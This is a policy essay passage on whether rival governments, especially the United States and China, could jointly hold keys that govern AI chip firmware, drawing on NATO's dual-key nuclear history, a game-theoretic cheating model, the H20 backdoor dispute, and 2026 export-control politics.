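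Other evidence suggests that the keys were largely for show. The Labour opposition was attacking the Conservative government for knowing so little about American nuclear operations in Britain. For missiles that might later go to American bases, the British requested a paragraph "which would at least appear to give the UK some physical control", according to Twigge and Scott. Time described press photographs, meant to reassure people, of an American major with his keys around his neck, next to the Thor switch marked "War" and "Peace".

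It is also unclear how much time a British prime minister would have had to use the veto. Sir Kenneth Cross, who commanded Britain's bombers and the Thors, said that he tried repeatedly to reach the Air Ministry during the Cuban crisis and got no answer, but one of his senior officers remembered continuous contact. If Cross was right, the air force held the British key during the crisis without being in contact with a minister.

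The keys also gave host countries no say in whether the missiles were removed. Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the United States would remove the Jupiters from Turkey. Turkey could veto their launch, but it did not learn of the deal at the time.

Britain's veto over most American nuclear forces on its territory existed only on paper. American bombers on British airfields, for example, had no British key. The Murphy–Dean agreement of June 1958 set out how the two governments would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain, or British forces with American warheads. Later leaders renewed it, according to *A matter of joint decision*. In May 1962 a member of parliament asked the defence minister whether consultation "as far as it is possible" was the same as joint decision. According to Hansard (1962), the minister replied that the president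 had the final say over American weapons in general, but that the agreement with Britain did require a joint decision.

In 1983, when American cruise missiles were due to arrive at Greenham Common, Britain had the chance to get a physical key again. The United States was willing to accept dual control if Britain bought the missiles, but Margaret Thatcher's government decided that the existing promise was good enough. This counts against the view that a key is worth much more than an agreement between friendly governments, but it is little evidence of what a key is worth between governments that distrust each other.

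Britain's Thor key seems to have been a real veto over something fairly small. Britain could use it to block the launch of 60 missiles, but not to stop American bombers taking off from Norfolk or to stay out of a war. An approver's vote on the rules for AI chips would matter much more if most of the world's advanced chips obeyed those rules, but otherwise would matter about as little as the Thor key.

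### A weapon waits, but a chip runs

NATO's arrangement and a shared governance key both let one government block another's use of dangerous hardware. Beyond that, the comparison gets weaker quickly.

The NATO governments were allies, but the United States still came to distrust a system that relied on a guard and a key, and replaced it with one that only the United States controlled. Rivals sharing custody of the keys to AI chips would start with less trust and would have no senior partner whose control the others would accept.

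The United States also owns the bombs. It can redesign them, change their codes or take them home. In 1975, when Turkey was closing American bases, US officials discussed removing the weapons and telling the Turks that there had been some mistake. In chip terms, the United States signs all the firmware, and the host has a say only in whether the device is used. By contrast, the chips under a treaty would belong to many companies in many countries, and no approver could collect them.

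The host country's veto over a dual-key weapon covers a single decision that both governments hope never to face, whereas an approver of the rules for AI chips could veto every change for as long as the chips lasted. Changes would come up for approval every few months, and the parties could bargain over each one.

Dual-key weapons and AI chips differ most in what happens when a government does nothing. A nuclear weapon is inert until somebody authorizes its use. If a code goes missing or a president cannot be reached, the weapon does not go off, which is the best outcome on almost any day. Lemnitzer's fear that the weapons would not work applied only in a war. An AI chip is meant to run all day, so if it stops working when its rules expire, the same fear would apply at every expiry date in peacetime. A blocking minority of approvers could then demand concessions in exchange for renewing the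 rules, whereas a NATO host has no such leverage when it refuses to cooperate in an ordinary year.

Dual key is therefore a poor model for licences that keep chips running, but a better one for exceptional permissions. If chips ran indefinitely under an agreed baseline, and only a training run above a very high limit needed signatures from two governments, a refusal would leave everything else working, much as a refusal under NATO's arrangement leaves a bomb in its vault. This is close to the joint approval of individual training runs that Sastry and colleagues described in 2024.

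The incentives for dual-key weapons differ from those for AI chips. NATO governments rarely mind when a nuclear weapon goes unused. A company that has spent billions of dollars preparing a training run would mind a great deal if another government refused to authorize it, and so would the company's own government if it suspected that the other was refusing in order to catch up.

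## Could the United States and China hold the keys together?

Every advanced AI chip could store two public keys, one American and one Chinese, and accept a policy update only if both governments had signed it. Neither government has proposed this, and Chinese officials do not appear to have commented publicly on a shared governance key. But American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the leading AI models, so rules that bound only one country would leave much of the danger in place. Older arrangements are a limited guide because Simmons's devices for the United States and the Soviet Union would have reported evidence rather than given commands, and NATO's dual keys were shared between allies, whereas the United States and China are rivals.

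### Why both might want a key

Each government says it cannot slow down because the other would not. Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, because China might carry on. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes his answer as an example of the assurance dilemma, in which two rivals would both gain from a deal but neither can be sure the other will keep it. The paper proposes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) as a solution. If each government held one of two required keys, neither could quickly lift a shared limit on its own.

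A key would also be just as powerful if its owner fell behind in AI. China has less computing power than the United States today, but its signature would count for as much as the American one, even if the gap grew. The United States would have the same protection if China overtook it. Aarne and Petrie connect this to the risk of war. A state that is strong militarily but losing ground in AI may feel pressure to use its forces while they still give it an advantage. A lasting say over how others used AI would reduce that pressure.

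Each side would also gain a say over the firmware on the other's chips. Today, Chinese companies that use Nvidia's chips depend on firmware that an American company signs, and the American government has no say over the firmware on Chinese chips.

### Why both might refuse

Under joint custody, each government would equip its most important data centres with hardware that its main rival had helped to design or approve, and it could not be sure that the rival had no hidden way in. It would also have to worry about chips outside the arrangement, since both countries can design AI chips and China is working hard to make its own.

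The worst case is still a secret flaw that lets one approver free its own chips and then veto any relief for the other. In a race between two countries, the cheater would gain an advantage over its only serious competitor. Each government would know that the other had this incentive, and that looking for such a flaw takes few resources and resembles ordinary security research.

### A model of the temptation to cheat

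Aarne and Petrie model the choice as a game between two states that already have an agreement. Each can keep to it or secretly break it. Once one detects a violation by the other, it abandons the agreement too, and they race. The model has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value to a state of the agreement continuing, with roughly today's balance of power and no catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1.
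- U(W) is the value of winning the race and avoiding catastrophe. If U(W) is 2, a state values winning twice as much as the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or humans losing control of AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the state that breaks the agreement first goes on to win. If the other side notices at once, this is close to 0.5.

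Losing the race and catastrophe are both worth 0. A state that cheats gets U(W), the value of winning, only if the race avoids catastrophe and that state wins, so its expected payoff is U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D). Cooperation holds when this is below 1, the value of cooperating.

In the main example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. Multiplying U(W) by 1 − P(doom) gives 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so cooperation holds if P(W|D) is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.74. A state would need roughly a three in four chance of winning to gain from cheating.

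If U(W) is 2 instead, the limit is 1 ÷ (2 × 0.9) = 0.56, so a state would cheat at odds only slightly better than even. A value of 2 is not extreme, because winning would be worth that much if two equal blocs valued resources in proportion to how much they had and the winner took everything. Aarne and Petrie estimate 2 to 10 for states that value resources this way, and settle on 1.5 as a compromise between these states and those that mostly want to keep what they have.

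Aarne and Petrie's 10% for P(doom) is also a judgement. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise this figure to 10% because the survey allowed for the possibility that countries would cooperate, and because a race could also cause lesser catastrophes.

They add that if P(doom) is high enough, cooperation is safe whatever the odds of winning, but the threshold they give, 1/U(W), is wrong. If a cheat is certain to win, P(W|D) is 1, and cheating is worse than cooperating only when U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is below 1. P(doom) must therefore exceed 1 − 1/U(W), which equals their threshold only when U(W) is 2.

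| U(W) | P(doom) | Cooperation holds if the cheat's chance of winning is below | Safe at any odds, by the published threshold? | Safe at any odds, by the corrected one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.74 | No | No |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.56 | No | No |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 | No | No |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | Any value | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.56 | Yes | No |

The error is dangerous in the last row, where both states value winning very highly. If they relied on the published threshold, they would conclude that they had nothing to fear from each other, even though a 60% chance of winning would be enough to tempt either of them. The error does not affect the 0.74 in the main example.

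### What the model leaves out

The same calculation applies to whether a state would join. Aarne and Petrie think that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning the race might join, given plausible values. With the values in their main example, the leader would not join, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8) and the agreement only 1. The leader would need to believe that P(doom) was above about 17%, or the other side would have to offer concessions that raised the agreement's value to the leader above 1.08. The weaker state, with a 20% chance of winning, can expect only 0.27 from racing and should be eager to sign. China is currently closer to that position than the United States, though Chinese leaders may not see it that way.

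Aarne and Petrie acknowledge several simplifications in the model. It treats every violation as total, although states can cheat a little, for instance by refusing one inspection or quietly studying how to break the enclosures. It also ignores the possibility that a state with a huge lead would slow down and make its own AI safer, which would make cheating more attractive.

Aarne and Petrie's model treats losing to a rival as being as bad as catastrophe, which they consider one of its most important simplifications. Most governments would rather lose to another government than to a runaway AI. If losing is instead worth 0.5, half as much as the agreement, the limit on P(W|D) in the main example falls from 0.74 to 0.61. If, in addition, U(W) is 2, the limit falls to 0.41, and a state would break the agreement even if going first gave it no advantage. Aarne and Petrie expect their basic conclusions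 to hold in a more realistic model. They seem right about which quantities matter, but too confident about whether two real governments would cooperate.

The model is more useful for comparing kinds of agreement. As an illustration, the side that cheats first might have a 55% chance of winning under a verification-based agreement, where the other side can respond at once, and an 80% chance under a shared ruleset, where the other side stays locked in. In the main example, cheating is then worth 0.74 under the verification-based agreement and 1.08 under the shared ruleset, so only the verification-based agreement holds. If U(W) is 2, that agreement barely holds, with cheating worth 0.99.

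This is the main reason Aarne and Petrie think agreements based on verification would probably be more stable than shared rulesets. They also see a weakness in verification, because both sides would have many unrestricted chips and, if the agreement collapsed, could immediately use them for anything it had forbidden. The resulting race would be more dangerous, although in the model that danger gives both sides another reason not to start it.

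A ruleset looks better if flaws in the hardware are very hard to find, because a state that cannot free its chips from the rules cannot use them to cheat. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much each government trusts the hardware.

### Trust in the chip: the H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator worried that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). The official account, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), mentioned calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips.

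Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. The regulator gave no public evidence of a backdoor at the time. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, defended the summons as in line with international practice, according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025). Within two weeks, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had been discouraging companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work.

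The Chinese government may have had other motives, such as helping its own chipmakers. But the episode shows that a proposal in Congress to require the feature was enough to make a chip suspect. A flexHEG chip would openly contain the kind of control that the regulator feared, so the United States would have to persuade China that the second key made the chip safe.

Nvidia would oppose it too. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published that August, argues that any built-in way to disable a chip is a permanent flaw that hackers will find. Its example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while keeping a way to listen in. Officials split each chip's key between two agencies so that neither could decrypt calls alone. This reassured few people, because both agencies belonged to the same government. Researchers also found a way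 to use the encryption while blocking the government's access.

Splitting the key between Washington and Beijing would address the complaint about a single government holding it, but not the risk of bugs. Part of Nvidia's objection is to secrecy, which publishing the design and rules would resolve. Nvidia's claim that such controls are always a bad idea is harder to assess because the company has billions of dollars in sales at stake.

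The best remedy for two rivals is probably the pair of guarantee processors, one from each bloc, that check each other's outputs. Aarne and Petrie think this would work best with exactly two blocs. Other countries could trust the device as long as they did not expect the two blocs to collude. With two processors, the security hardware might add 10% to the cost of a chip instead of 5%.

The factories would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie would station a representative of each bloc on site, send processors to randomly chosen laboratories for testing, and examine one in every thousand finished devices in great detail. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the detailed examinations would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance is only about 10%, and a single altered device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

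### Chips made without the other's help

Either government could escape a shared ruleset by making its own unrestricted chips. Gaps in each country's supply chain have so far been the main obstacle to doing this, but both governments are now trying to depend less on each other.

Chinese investment in companies such as Biren and Moore Threads grew partly in response to American export controls, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that advanced chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because developers such as the Chinese company DeepSeek have learned to do more with less computing. If so, control over the best chips would also give a joint authority less power each year. Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms help everyone, so whoever has the most computing power will usually stay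 ahead, and rules need only cover the frontier as it advances. They may be right about who leads, but if models become dangerous at some fixed level of ability, a state could eventually build one on chips outside the agreement.

American policy pushed in the same direction in late 2026. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Overseas data centres had let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips without importing them. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that one of these developers, Moonshot, would expect to take twice as long between major releases if it lost that access entirely. So American chips still matter a great deal in China, and the United States could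 offer access to them in return for China joining an agreement. But each new restriction makes Chinese chipmakers more determined to replace American chips.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already made public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. The exemption would help a guarantee processor with a published design, but engineers from the two countries developing one together might need permission from both governments before exchanging drafts.

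If the two countries' chip industries separate completely, joint custody will require Chinese factories to put an American public key into Chinese chips, and American designers to put a Chinese key into American chips. Neither country could then use its exports as leverage, and each would have to open its factories to the other's inspectors.

### Living with the other's veto

A voting threshold is hardest to set when there are only two approvers. If a lifetime extension needs one signature, either government can secretly prolong old rules, but if it needs both, either can stop every chip in both countries by refusing to sign.

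A third approver, such as a neutral state or an oversight body, would help if it could sign extensions but not changes, and if an extension needed any two of the three signatures. Neither the United States nor China could then stop the chips alone, and neither could hide an extension from the other without the third party's help. Both countries would put heavy pressure on the third keyholder.

The more basic problem is that each government would be giving its rival a veto over part of its economy. Both already have vetoes at the UN Security Council, but those mostly prevent collective action and don't let China stop an American company from using its own computers. The 2025 version of the Chip Security Act, a bill to keep exported chips out of China, prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS. It is hard to imagine the same Congress agreeing that chips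 in the United States should need a signature from China to run.

China has objected to American power over its technology for years. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", and supports discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations. This could be read as an opening for joint control, since a shared key would replace one held by the United States alone. But the document also stresses respect for national sovereignty, which would be hard to reconcile with an American veto over Chinese data centres.

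Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and other Chinese scientists joined Western researchers in the *IDAIS-Venice Statement* (2024), which calls for research into ways for states to check one another's claims about AI safety. Supporting such research is a much smaller commitment than accepting a foreign veto over AI chips.

### Catching a cheat

In the model, P(W|D) depends largely on the speed of detection. Aarne and Petrie would combine a registry of chips and factories with random inspections, tamper-resistant cameras, and logs of when each chip was switched off. They also expect intelligence agencies to keep looking for secret data centres, for example by studying satellite images or noticing when leading researchers change their habits. The United States and China already spy on each other intensively, which should make a large secret project risky, but an agency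 that finds one may not want to reveal how it knows.

Aarne and Petrie expect a census of existing chips to be fairly complete, because a few large companies own most of them. But it would probably miss many smuggled chips, whose owners have good reason to hide them. CSIS cites estimates that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips reached China through grey markets after October 2022, and allegations that Huawei used front companies to get more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

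Chips that prove their location could help. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge, the chip signs it, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. CSIS puts the cost at less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers. It also reports warnings from critics that a state could fool the system with proxies or artificial delays. Delays only make a chip appear farther away, so they wouldn't let a chip in China pass for one in Singapore. A more serious threat is that someone could extract the chip's private key and use it on a machine in Singapore.

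Chips that don't report in are another problem, because cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and some data centres have no outside connection. A chip's location also reveals little about who is using it. As CSIS points out, a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

Companies disagree about whether tracking chips is feasible, and some may not hold a consistent position. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put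 nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

Inspections matter at least as much for a treaty. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspectors need to arrive at random or with very little notice, since owners can otherwise move the evidence. The bill also gives the department up to a year to impose its requirement. Even if the requirement works, it will show only whether chips have gone somewhere forbidden, not what anyone runs on them.

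### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

American politics was moving towards denying China chips rather than sharing control of them. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a set of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. If it passed, the United States would have to change the law again before it could offer China those chips as part of a deal.

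Most Americans agree. In a Reagan Institute survey from the same day, 57% supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes how Senate Democrats also put pressure on Trump, holding a news conference about his dealings with Xi Jinping while the two leaders were meeting in September. A president who offered China a key would face critics in both parties, and a formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

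China would have reason to doubt that an American commitment would last. President Trump scrapped his predecessor's main rule on chip exports in May 2025. According to Chatham House, he later relaxed controls on Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell, and put a 25% tariff on it, while Congress tried to tighten the controls. A new president could not undo a shared ruleset alone, which might appeal to China but would also make the Senate more cautious.

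Chow (2026) reported in July that Beijing had denounced the American measures as a threat to global supply chains. China's internal debate is much harder to follow than its public position. A Chinese leader would not have to win a contested vote on a treaty, but the security officials who told companies to avoid the H20 would presumably object to a chip with an American key in it.

The two governments are at least talking. After the September summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. In its account, China said that AI should always remain under human control, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI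 arms race has a new front*.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this. The incident channel could become useful, since a joint authority would need a way to discuss a suspected violation quickly. But the governments are far from signing firmware together if they cannot yet put a general principle about AI in writing.

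### Smaller steps

Three more modest arrangements would test parts of the idea without giving either country control over the other's industry.

| Arrangement | What each government could do alone | What would need both signatures | Effect if one refuses to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate national keys | Write the rules for chips on its own soil | Nothing | None |
| A shared key for a few test sites | Run all its other data centres as it likes | Any rule change at the test sites | The sites keep their old rules or stop |
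| A joint veto on loosening | Tighten the rules on its own chips | Raising an agreed limit | The limit stays where it is |

With *separate national keys*, each government would sign the rules for chips in its own territory, and those chips would send the other government signed statements of which rules they were running. Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar idea, in which a chip needs a licence from the government of the place where its owner means to use it. Neither country could switch off the other's chips, so this avoids the veto problem. It is a verification-based agreement that each government enforces at home. A government could still drop its rules at any time, but the statements would then change or stop, and the other government could respond the same day. Chip owners would face the greatest risk, because their own government could use its key against them.

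*A shared key for test sites* could start with one data centre in each country. The two governments might use the sites to run safety tests on AI models that both wanted to understand, while their engineers tried to break into spare devices. They would learn more from rehearsing a refusal, a lost key and an urgent patch than from another design paper. A failure would do little harm because only a few thousand chips would be at stake, but a government that behaves well under those conditions may behave differently when all the chips are at stake. The sites would not restrain anyone's AI development, and the one in China might need an exemption from American export law.

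A joint veto on loosening the limits would come closest to real shared control. Both governments would sign a ceiling, such as a maximum size for training runs, and each could set a lower limit for its own chips. Raising the ceiling would require both signatures. If the ceiling had no expiry date, every chip would keep running as before when one government refused to sign, so neither could use a refusal to shut down the other's data centres.

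The joint veto works only for rules that a chip can compare. A chip can easily check that one number is lower than another, but no general method can determine whether one complicated program permits more than another. The veto would therefore have to cover only a few numerical settings, and both governments would have to sign the firmware that reads them. Each government should be able to undo its own stricter limits, as long as it stays under the ceiling. Otherwise, neither would risk trying them.

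A government that used the secret flaw to free its own chips could still refuse to raise the ceiling for the other's. The agreement could release one side's chips automatically if the other stopped proving that it was complying. But a government could then free its own chips by blocking the other's messages, so neutral logging machines would have to confirm that the proofs had really stopped. Even then, a government that could fake its proofs could cheat without triggering the release.

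Another approach needs no shared key. Belfield (2024) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only countries whose AI regulation an international agency has certified should be allowed to import advanced chips. This could work well for countries that have to buy their chips abroad, but it gives no reassurance about the United States itself and would have less effect on China as Chinese chips improved.

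Separate national keys are the most promising first step, because they need the least trust and would produce the evidence that the other arrangements depend on. After several years of checking the other's statements and trying to break the devices that produced them, each government would have a much better idea of whether a secret flaw was likely. A shared ceiling might then be worth negotiating. Before that, each would have to take the hardware largely on faith from a government it distrusts.
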